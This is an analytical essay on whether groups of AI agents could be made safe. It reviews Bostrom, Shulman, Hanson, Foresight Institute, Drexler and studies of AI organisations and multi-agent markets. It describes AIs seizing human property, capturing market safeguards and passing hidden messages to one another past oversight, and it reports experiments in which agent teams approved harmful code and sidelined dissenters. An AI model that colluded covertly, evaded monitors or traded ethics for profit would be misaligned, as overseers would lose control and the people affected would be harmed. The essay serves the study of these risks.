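Artificial agents could have simple designs and goals explicitly written by their builders. They would begin with no power, and builders could copy them. Bostrom compares this copying to the way interchangeable parts changed manufacturing. A manager who knows how one copy behaves in a job knows a good deal about how the next will behave. Emulations would also be easy to copy, but their motives would be as complex as ours.

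Artificial agents might also lack fear, pride, remorse and attachment to family and friends, which make human behaviour easier to predict. They wouldn't have the unconscious body language that makes it hard for people to hide their intentions, and they might take gambles that people would refuse. A small change to an algorithm might produce a sudden jump in ability, which would be especially dangerous for the review panel because it depends on small steps.

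The argument for artificial agents looks weaker than it did in 2014. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learned much of their behaviour from human writing. People can copy and reset them, as Bostrom expected, but their workings are complex and their builders can't determine their goals by inspecting them. Emulations still look better on motives, but they don't exist, whereas researchers can already experiment on organisations of language models.

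### Shulman's superorganisms

If a project did have emulations, they might form tightly united groups whether or not anyone designed them to. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms, meaning that their members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, like insects in a colony. He argues that superorganisms would have a large economic advantage over emulations that cared mainly about their own survival.

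People's productivity varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A company could save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the most successful and start the next generation from them. Both methods require workers who accept deletion, because a selfish emulation would try to escape.

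Some people might accept being deleted and replaced by a copy of themselves saved the night before. In a survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion because they value a cause more than their own lives, as a soldier may.

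Copying alone wouldn't create this loyalty. Bostrom points out that if Bob is selfish, he and his copy each care about themselves, so they have different goals. A superorganism therefore requires a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its creator must be able to give many agents the same final goal, though not necessarily one the creator likes.

If superorganisms are possible at all, competition could spread them. Owners would keep making emulations until their wages fell to the cost of the computers they ran on, and even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't. Shulman also imagines a war in which retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-interested citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its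 losses and might consider the war worthwhile.

Saved copies would also prevent members' values from drifting apart. Each copy would work for a short period before being replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, so a police force could remain equally loyal for as long as someone wanted. Shulman thought such police could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism. Rival states could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, and reset them regularly so that no copy could carry secrets home. This could help states agree to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. A singleton would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a world government with bad values.

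Shulman concluded that people might do best to select, test and educate the earliest emulations carefully, because later superorganisms could inherit their character. Shulman's seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended this argument to intelligent software in general, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone learning to emulate brains.

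### Drift and learning

Members who are reset every evening can't do work that takes a year, because they forget everything. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting members only when their jobs allow it, and having less experienced members supervise the rest. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of its original judges, give each a different summary of the case, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

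When a fresh judge objects to an experienced judge's views, it's harder to tell what has gone wrong, because the experienced judge may have drifted from the institution's values or may have learned something. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid the arguments that caused the disagreement, or even stop all work in philosophy. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this as feasible and expresses the hope that few institutions would choose it.

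Bostrom's review panel has the same difficulty. Its original members are meant to notice when enhanced members no longer share their values, but a moral improvement would look much like corruption to the original members. Bostrom mentions elsewhere in his book that burning cats was popular in sixteenth-century Paris. A panel of unmodified Parisians from that time might well have judged their descendants' concern for animals a defect and restored those descendants to an earlier version.

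## Can shared law replace shared values?

The Parisian panel would fail because it would have to judge whether other minds had good values. Some economists and computer scientists think people could avoid judging the values of AI systems. Most people live peacefully beside neighbours whose religion or politics they dislike, because everyone obeys roughly the same law. If AI systems obeyed that law too, their other goals might not matter much.

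### Choosing a country to retire to

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, defends this view in *Prefer Law to Values*. He thought his students and a group of experts were both worrying about the wrong thing when they considered future robots. When he asked the students what kind of robots they would like, most seemed to want weak ones that were short, stupid and easy to kill. The experts, two dozen people at a workshop, were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but they thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

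Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to live near people they like, sell their skills, buy good things cheaply, and not fear for their lives or property. Few would look for a place where the inhabitants are short and sickly, or choose one by reading surveys of national values. He thinks people should judge immigrants in a similar way. Capable, law-abiding immigrants make good trading partners almost regardless of their beliefs. Their tastes have only small effects, such as crowding a hiking trail or leading shops to stock food that the locals also like.

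On this view, robots will resemble immigrants until they become vastly more capable than people. After that, people will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. Pensioners have little work to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

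In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was AI with values that people could prove benign. Hanson would rather prepare by having courts strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their old age and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He would also make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent.

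These analogies leave out the role of shared values. A British pensioner in Spain relies on Spanish courts, but also on Spaniards who would be horrified if someone murdered her for her flat. Countries that are safe to retire to usually have both, so we can't infer from them how safe she would be if only the courts protected her.

It also matters why a robot would obey the law. In the mailing-list message *Re: Thinking about the future*, Bostrom (1996) took Hanson to mean that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come for it, though he feared he had misunderstood. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* suggested instead that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values as well.

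Getting robots to obey the law because they care about it requires solving at least part of the problem of giving AI good goals, although it helps that laws are already written down. Hanson mostly relies instead on robots obeying because it is in their interest. Nobody then has to know their goals, but somebody has to make sure crime doesn't benefit beings much cleverer than any human police officer.

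### Is civilisation already a friendly superintelligence?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines. They explain what they mean by its intelligence with a thought experiment that Miller and Eric Drexler published in 1988, in which someone passes problems through a window into a sealed box and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can do little besides turn light into chemical energy. A box with a clever person in it can solve many more problems, and a box containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more.

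Peterson and her co-authors think civilisation is a superintelligence that already serves people, though imperfectly, because so much of what happens in it is voluntary. Suppose a loaf costs a baker £2 to make and is worth £4 to a customer. If the customer buys it for £3, each gains £1 by their own standards, and neither needs to know anything about the other's philosophy. Economists call a change "Pareto-preferred" if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and her co-authors say civilisation has no utility function but tends to grow in Pareto-preferred directions, much as a plant grows towards light.

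They would therefore admit AI systems to civilisation as new members, working for many different owners and purposes, instead of building one AI to run the world. They argue that if people could control a powerful AI well enough to give it the right goal, they could also prevent it from taking over. People could then use the same technology to make many AIs that hold one another in check. Nobody would have to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a later version of the argument, even says that we needn't worry about future intelligences' goals as long as those intelligences can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation.

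That condition is very demanding. Peterson and colleagues point out that civilisation has survived large institutions, which they also regard as superintelligences. But those institutions are slow and depend on human staff, so their record is weaker evidence about AI. The argument also requires computers that no AI can break into. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets its security specification, and such a proof holds however clever the attacker is. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof of this kind, but it assumes that the hardware works as described. Peterson and colleagues estimate that a trustworthy processor would be at least ten times slower than a standard one, and the industry usually rejects security measures that reduce performance by 3 per cent.

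### The US Constitution

Peterson and colleagues' main precedent is the US Constitution, whose framers had to design a very powerful institution out of people they didn't trust. James Madison's worry was similar to the modern worry about a superintelligence with bad values. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that a government must be able to control both the governed and itself.

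The Constitution gives each official only the powers needed for the job, which computer scientists call the principle of least privilege. A program that prints documents, for example, should not be able to delete them. The Constitution also divides power between institutions with conflicting interests. Congress can refuse to fund a president's plan, and a president can veto a law. This makes government slow, but Peterson and colleagues think the delay is worth accepting to avoid much worse outcomes.

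They call this approach "depessimizing", or trying to avoid the worst outcomes rather than find the best one. Suppose one design for a world with AI has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny worth −1,000. Its expected value is 90 − 100 = −10. A slower design with more disagreement that reliably produces an outcome worth 40 is much better, even though it will never produce the best result.

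The US Constitution is good evidence that rules can restrain people who want power. It is weaker evidence about AI, as Peterson and colleagues partly admit, because the framers knew human nature and had centuries of political history to study. Its checks also work only if members of different branches want different things. Presidents and senators are rivals with separate careers, but two AIs with separate jobs might be copies of one model. Foresight Institute also describes an experiment in which one AI hid forbidden inside information in a remark about the weather and a second AI decoded it.

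### Why a race for one AI could start a war

Trying to build a single all-powerful AI could be dangerous even before it is finished. Foresight Institute warns that if one country seems about to build an AI that can take over the world, its rivals have a reason to attack first.

Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if a rival takes over and 40 if it starts a war now to prevent this. If it puts the chance of a takeover at p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so attacking looks better when p is above 40 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, and may attack early because it expects to be attacked. Because each side acts on its beliefs, the war could start even if an AI capable of such a takeover were impossible to build.

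Giving the AI good goals doesn't solve this problem, because other countries would have to believe that it was friendly to them too. A project that had solved every technical problem might still cause a nuclear war by announcing its success. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against aiming for a single friendly agent.

But a world of many AIs may not avoid the danger. To protect everyone from advanced weapons, Peterson and colleagues propose a worldwide network of automatic monitors that watch one another and take immediate physical action against any that break the rules. They say the network would have "an effective monopoly of force". No single person or company would own it, but like a singleton, it would have no rival able to resist it. A country that finished its own version early might use it for a first strike. Peterson and colleagues propose that all the major powers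 switch the network on together, but admit that they see no simple answer if one of them doesn't wait.

### Services and markets

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how highly capable AI could develop without anyone building a single general agent. Companies would offer AI services, each of which would do a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stop. Developing new AI is also a collection of technical tasks, so services could gradually automate that too. The AI industry as a whole would then improve very quickly, without any single system rewriting itself. People could buy superhuman work on almost any subject from systems that had no plans for the world.

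In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are less confident that the services would remain separate. They describe a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each have only some of the necessary skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. If enough agents can find and hire one another, the network might become generally intelligent without anyone intending it or noticing.

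They want agents to trade in a market designed for safety. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on such markets, classifies them by whether people designed them or they simply emerged, and by how easily their activity can spill over into the ordinary economy. It treats an unplanned market with open boundaries as the default outcome. Tomašev and colleagues favor a planned one, with monitored gateways to the outside world. Better isolation makes the market safer but less useful, since agents are valuable for their effects outside it.

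Their proposal has four layers of protection: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring by people and machines, and outside regulation. Many of the measures have precedents in finance. Every agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly, as they do on stock exchanges. Regulators could also limit how much computing power any agent or group of agents controlled.

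An agent that wanted a risky job would first have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating would earn the agent 100 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the bond must be above 500 to deter it. If the agent becomes clever enough to escape detection 99 times in 100, the bond must be above 10,000. So a market that restrains today's agents might not restrain more capable ones unless the overseers also improve.

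Tomašev and colleagues think it may be easier to regulate visible dealings between many agents than the hidden reasoning of one. That is plausible, but they also require every agent in the market to be aligned individually, so their market would add to good values rather than replace them. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures do not exist yet. They also worry that a company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the market's central infrastructure and switch off the safeguards or turn them against everyone else.

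### When does trade beat theft?

A simple model helps to show what these rules have to achieve. Suppose that an AI gains 5 a year by trading with people, and that it could instead take everything they own, which would be worth 80 to it but would end the trade. It has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that it values a gain next year at 95 per cent of the same gain today. Trading for ever is then worth

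5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100.

Trade is worth 100 to the AI and robbery is worth 80, so the AI trades, even if it doesn't like people and there are no police. But if machines learn to do nearly everything better and people's contribution falls to 1 a year, trade is worth only 20, and the AI does better by robbing them. The switch happens when people's contribution falls below 4 a year, because 4 / 0.05 = 80.

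A more patient AI is safer only if the stolen goods are worth 80 once and then run out. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1 a year is worth 100, which is more than the 80. But if the 80 comes from land or power stations that yield 4 a year, the more patient AI will value them at 400 and still prefer theft.

Foresight Institute replies that people could still trade with AIs that were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he gives her more time for surgery. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the secretary a living. If a person can earn 1 a year and needs food, land and energy worth 10, trade won't keep him alive. An AI might also put his land to better use. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, powerful AIs would gain by taking people's property once they could replace the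 people immediately and use the resources so much better that the gain outweighed the losses from the theft.

Peterson and colleagues accept that civilisation will serve people only while they have skills or capital to offer. They expect skills to lose most of their value, so they want to give everyone capital. They support Drexler's proposal for an Inheritance Day, when everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. People could trade some of their share at once, and trustees would release the rest gradually, as they might for a child who inherits a fortune. The plan would take nothing that anyone already owned, so it might meet less opposition than taxing the rich. But nobody has worked out how to define an equal share, and the value of a distant star depends entirely on whether AIs respect the owner's claim to it.

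Capital also protects people less than skill does. Suppose a person owns a solar farm that produces 10 a year, and an AI rents it for 8 and keeps 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, renting is worth 2 / 0.05 = 40 to the AI. Taking the farm is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200, because the AI no longer pays rent. Giving people more property therefore increases what the AI can gain by trading with them, but also what it can gain by robbing them. Skill is harder to steal because its owner has to keep working.

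So people without useful skills need somebody to enforce the law. In the earlier example, where people contribute 1 a year, the AI gains 60 more by robbing them than by trading with them. If courts have an even chance of imposing a fine of 150, the expected fine is 75, so the AI obeys the law. At a one-in-five chance, the expected fine drops to 30 and the AI robs them. By that time, most of the judges and police might be AIs.

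### Would robbing people endanger everyone's law?

Hanson argues that AIs would have their own reasons to protect people's property. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he repeats an example from an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but they know that all the blond people might be next, "and who knows where it would all end?" AIs that robbed people would likewise weaken the property and contract rules they use every day among themselves.

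Suppose all the AIs together would gain 60 by robbing people, and their own law is worth 1,000 to them. If the robbery has a chance q of destroying that law, it costs them 1,000q on average, so it is profitable only if q is below 6 per cent. If their economy grows until the law is worth 10,000 and people's property doesn't grow, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. So Hanson's argument becomes stronger as AIs become richer, provided that people own a shrinking share of the wealth. If people's investments grow as fast as the AI economy, the limit stays at 6 per cent.

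Everything then depends on q, which may be tiny. The example of tall people works because height has no natural dividing line and because, as Hanson says, short people have tall friends. He observes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture. AIs and people could be much more separate than that. An AI could support a rule that beings with biological brains may not own property without worrying that it would later apply to AIs.

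Law has often excluded one group while protecting everyone else. The US Constitution originally required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and slavery remained legal for more than 75 years after the Constitution took effect. During that time, courts enforced contracts between free citizens, including contracts for the sale of enslaved people. The exclusion eventually contributed to a civil war that nearly destroyed the country, which gives Hanson's argument some support. But the war came too late for most of the people the law had excluded, and it ended slavery partly because many free people thought slavery was wrong. If AIs had no concern for people, the law they shared would lack that source of reform.

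Hanson's advice to make the line between people and AIs less prominent is sensible because if AIs and people owned companies together, used the same courts and depended on the same kinds of pension, nobody could easily rob one group without damaging the other. The danger is that AIs gradually separate from people, trading mostly with each other and settling disputes too quickly for human courts. People would still have legal rights, but fewer AIs would lose anything if the courts stopped enforcing them.

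### People outside the exchange

Voluntary trade can harm people who take no part in it. If a factory and its customer each gain 10 from a sale, but the factory's smoke harms the neighbours by 30, the sale leaves the world worse off by 10 even though both traders agreed to it. Peterson and colleagues say that voluntary exchange tends to benefit its participants without involuntarily harming anyone else, but this is only a tendency, and it depends on laws about harms like smoke.

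Tomašev and colleagues would tax such side effects, as economists have recommended since Arthur Pigou in 1920. A tax of 30 on the smoke makes the sale unprofitable. If the smoke does only 5 worth of damage, the tax is 5 and the sale goes ahead. In their own example, one agent fills a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. A program would charge the agent according to how closely its text resembles what the database already holds, so an agent whose text is 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee.

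This works when someone can measure the damage and the victims can get it taxed. Animals can't measure the damage done to them or get it taxed. They can't own property, sign contracts or vote, and people farm and kill them in enormous numbers. Foresight Institute attributes this to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species, and hopes that people can establish them with AI in time. But the example shows how a capable society may treat beings that have little to offer in trade when few of its members care about them.

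A reader's comment on Hanson's reply to Chalmers gives a more extreme case. Oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires, so AIs might one day regard it as a dangerous pollutant. Suppose 100 trillion AIs vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They pay for the oxygen of the 10 billion people alive at the time, but anyone born later has to buy it at the market price. The AIs would outvote people 10,000 to one, and they wouldn't have stolen anything, because nobody owns the air.

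A law against harmful pollution wouldn't prevent this, because the two sides would disagree about which gas was the pollutant. People could try to settle the question in advance by giving everyone a right to breathable air. They would then need similar rights to sunlight, bearable temperatures and anything else that a very different kind of mind might want to change. Each right would require the kind of judgement about what is good for people that shared law was supposed to make unnecessary. The list would be shorter than a full account of human values, and easier to agree on. But if the AIs could amend the law, it would last only as long as enough of them had a reason to keep it.

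## Do groups of well-behaved AI agents behave well?

Nobody can yet observe a society of AIs amending its laws, but researchers can put a dozen language models in a simulated company, give them a shared goal, and compare their work with what one copy of the model produces alone. If the company behaves worse, it fails one of the eight conditions for a friendly collective, which is that the members' good conduct survives when they are combined. The main experiments date from 2026, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took part in the most detailed ones.

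### One model, alone or as a company

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and organisations made up of copies of the same model handled twelve tasks. The members of an organisation had different roles, communicated with one another and worked towards a shared goal. In the main experiment, nobody instructed them to misbehave.

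In ten of the tasks, the organisation was a consultancy. A client asked for a proposal, such as a plan to make a regional bank larger and more profitable. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another about it, and a communications director wrote the final version. Each request was based on one of the largest recent enforcement actions by a US federal agency, so each had a profitable solution that the agency had formally alleged was unlawful. Countrywide Financial had solved the same problem as the bank's through discriminatory lending, which led to a settlement of more than $300 million.

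In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a program among several programmers, who needed a colleague's approval for each part. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

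Another language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics scale came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so it measures whether a group keeps to the principles its members learned in training. Shen and colleagues don't claim to measure ethics more broadly. They asked the single agent to imagine a discussion between the consultancy's staff before writing, so that role-play alone wouldn't explain a difference between its proposals and the group's. The software needed no grader because page views and missed sepsis cases can be counted directly.

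On average, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Some of this gap came from refusals. Single agents refused more often, and an agent that declines a request, such as writing a predatory lending plan, gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. On a request to help a social media company grow, for example, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the organisation 3.41.

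The grader might simply have given higher scores to cautious language, so crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agent 0.72, compared with the grader's 0.42 and 0.85. The crowdworkers were not specialists in ethics, and their ratings of individual proposals agreed with the grader's only moderately (a correlation of 0.57), but the gap between their averages was still about four fifths as large as the grader's.

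Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a group that is better at making money will tend to look less ethical. The result shows that the group made a different trade-off from the one its members made alone, not that the members became worse when they met. This difference in trade-offs matters just as much to a borrower whom the bank overcharges.

The structure of the organisation made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without, and the gap persisted. The members' instructions mattered more. Ethics scores rose with the share of agents given ordinary prompts rather than prompts to ignore ethics.

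### How the group lost its members' scruples

After reading the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong, Shen and colleagues concluded that dividing up the work had narrowed what each agent thought about. A manager who splits a task writes a short description of each part, and agents tend to miss whatever the description leaves out. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those told to make a financial projection or search the web did so without raising any. Single agents saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

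The software shows the same thing. In 30 of 50 runs on the news task, the single agent's program combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. In 37 of 50 runs, the team's program used a language model with no explicit safeguards. Each programmer on the team may have built a sensible component, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the finished program would spread lies.

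Some agents noticed problems but couldn't get the group to act on them. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents without objections.

A group's rule for handling objections could matter more than how often its members object. Suppose each of ten agents would refuse a certain request 30 per cent of the time when working alone, and that they decide independently. If the group carries on without anyone who refuses, the client gets no proposal only when all ten refuse, which happens about six times in a million. If a single refusal stops the work, the group turns the client away 97 per cent of the time. Copies of one model won't decide independently, so the results for real groups would be less extreme.

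The agents in the software team deferred to each other too readily. One programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests and signed off. Such a review may be worse than none, because the author and the reviewer each rely on the other to guard against problems.

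### Do newer models do better?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model might be more careful everywhere, or it might be better specifically at working in groups. To separate these effects, they fitted the equation

score = β₁ × organisation + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × organisation × newer model,

where each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The equation also adjusts for differences between the consultancy tasks. With the old model, the gap between an organisation and a single agent is β₁, and with the new one it is β₁ + β₃. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gaps were as follows.

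| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis program | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News program | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model raised the scores of both by 0.21, so the gap did not change.

Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on Claude's constitution even when it worked alone, so there was little room for groups to score worse. Shen and colleagues then graded it against OpenAI's own published principles and found differences in only some tasks, such as the one about the bank. GPT-5-mini often couldn't send emails in the right format, so its organisations hardly functioned, and we can learn little about ethics from their results.

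The results for Opus 4.5 suggested that better training might solve the problem without any research on groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models, four of them newer than Opus 4.1. Several of the researchers had worked on the first study, so this isn't an independent replication. The software teams it tested each had one manager and eight programmers, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

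In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 people, so it must miss at least half of the cases. Catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

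per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which target to miss. The table shows how far the team fell below a single agent, in percentage points. For sepsis, the measure is the share of cases that the program caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were true.

| Model | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
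| Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five. Its teams did much worse than a single copy on sepsis, missing about 16 more of the 28 cases, but almost as well on news. An operator who tested only the news team would not have discovered the sepsis team's poor performance. In the consultancy, Srinivasan and colleagues again found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 and some gaps with Opus 4.7, but smaller ones with the other models.

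So although the sepsis gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, that didn't start a trend. Team design also seems to matter, since Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in the first study and only about 5 in the second. Nobody has found a rule that uses a model's ability to predict how well its teams will behave.

### Making safety somebody's job

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume that somebody else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the sepsis task by having another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents, for example, did each of these less often than single agents did.

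They then tried various changes to improve the teams. The first column of figures below shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The second shows how much of that gain remained after they allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change | Gain | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
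| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat for the team | 13 | 3 |
| Written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Srinivasan and colleagues didn't assign the behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgement despite instructions to rely on quoted evidence. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

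Many obvious remedies didn't reliably close the gap. These included having programmers review one another's work, giving them their own reviewers, and sending everything to the manager, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Bostrom's review panels could have the same problem if each reviewer expected another to object.

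The best results came from giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document for everyone. The document seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts, though it didn't lead to more testing. Even this combination left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

A safety lead is a practical remedy for a company that uses AI teams today. It is less satisfying as a plan for a friendly collective, because it gives one agent authority over everything the others do, and a lead with bad goals would have the same authority. The group becomes about as good as its lead, as also happens when a group avoids contradiction by letting one member decide. Srinivasan and colleagues also aimed only to make the team behave as well as one copy of the model, so they didn't investigate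 whether a group could be more trustworthy than its members.

### Reliable work from unreliable members

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that a group can be more trustworthy than its members. Banks and courts separate duties and have one person check another's work rather than rely on finding perfect people. Waites thinks AI groups should do the same.

He built a system for writing documents that divides the work between several agents. A Composer writes a draft. A Corroborator, with access to all the sources, checks whether they support the draft's claims. A Critic, without access to the sources, judges whether the argument is clear and complete. A human reviewer might break the rules and look at forbidden documents, but the software gives the Critic no way to open them.

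Over 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 per cent of the drafts it checked as fabricated. The system finished 69 per cent of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. Quality scores rose by 79 per cent between the first draft and the accepted one, and each finished task cost about 29 cents. In one case, Waites asked for a literature review but supplied only raw search records. The system invented material at first, but over five rounds it shifted to refusing the task and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had told it to.

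These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. A task ends successfully only when the draft is good enough to accept, so the scores of finished tasks would probably rise under almost any procedure that kept revising. Waites didn't compare the system with one agent that revised its own draft four times, or with a group whose Critic could see the sources. We also don't know how many inventions the Corroborator missed. Waites calls his case studies illustrative observations from a working system, not controlled experiments, and all of them used models from the Claude 4.5 family. He also says that the system wrote the paper, under his direction, from its own source code and his notes.

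Restricting what agents can see is a safeguard in Waites's system but a cause of harm in Shen and colleagues' software teams. One difference is that Waites's Critic and Corroborator both see the whole draft, and it has to satisfy both. In Shen's teams, programmers worked on separate parts and approved one another's parts, so the finished program could go out without anyone having judged it. The safety lead restored that check. Another difference is that fabrication is unusually easy to catch, because the Corroborator can compare a claim with its source, whereas no source document settles whether a plan to lay off 500 people is fair.

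### Which failures can better rules repair?

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, used artificial puzzles to run the kind of controlled comparison that Waites did not. The aim was to find out which group failures designers could repair with a more capable model, and which they could repair by changing the group's rules about who sees what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared records, and how it presents them to whoever decides.

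In one puzzle, the group had to choose the correct answer from 12 options. Sixteen cards each held a clue, such as "the answer is neither K nor E", and no worker saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. Under Han's rules, the workers copied their clues into a shared table, a program checked each entry against the original card, and a final agent chose an answer from the table.

| Workers and cards | Share of the decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
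|---|---|---|
| Three workers with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three workers with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four workers with four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

Han used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With the full set of rules, groups of this model beat a model with 70 billion parameters by 58 percentage points, although the larger model had the same cards and made the same number of calls. The larger model reasons better but can only use the clues that reach it.

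Checking evidence also helped. When some of the reports were invalid, groups that checked them got every answer right, while agents that only thought about them for longer got every answer wrong. In another puzzle, several reports repeated the same mistake. Voting and debate did not correct it, but checking the reports let the small model beat the large one by 68 points.

An extra procedure can also help by accident, for instance by making the model spend longer on the problem. Han therefore ran some comparisons in which the group kept the whole procedure but the signal it relied on was useless. The credit due to a rule is

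Γ = (gain when the signal works) − (gain when the signal is broken).

For example, if checking reports raised accuracy by 50 points but pretending to check them raised it by 10, the rule's effect would be 40 points. A rule for keeping shared records up to date did rather poorly on this test. Its effect was 15 points with each of two models and 30 with a third, and only the 30 was clearly above zero.

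Rules are also limited by what outsiders can observe. In Han's simulation of agents that could profit from false reports, punishment changed behaviour only when an audit could show that a report was false. A rule can also stop helping once a model is capable enough to do directly what the rule did for it. A collective might therefore stop needing some of its institutions as its members become more capable, while still needing to get information to whoever makes decisions.

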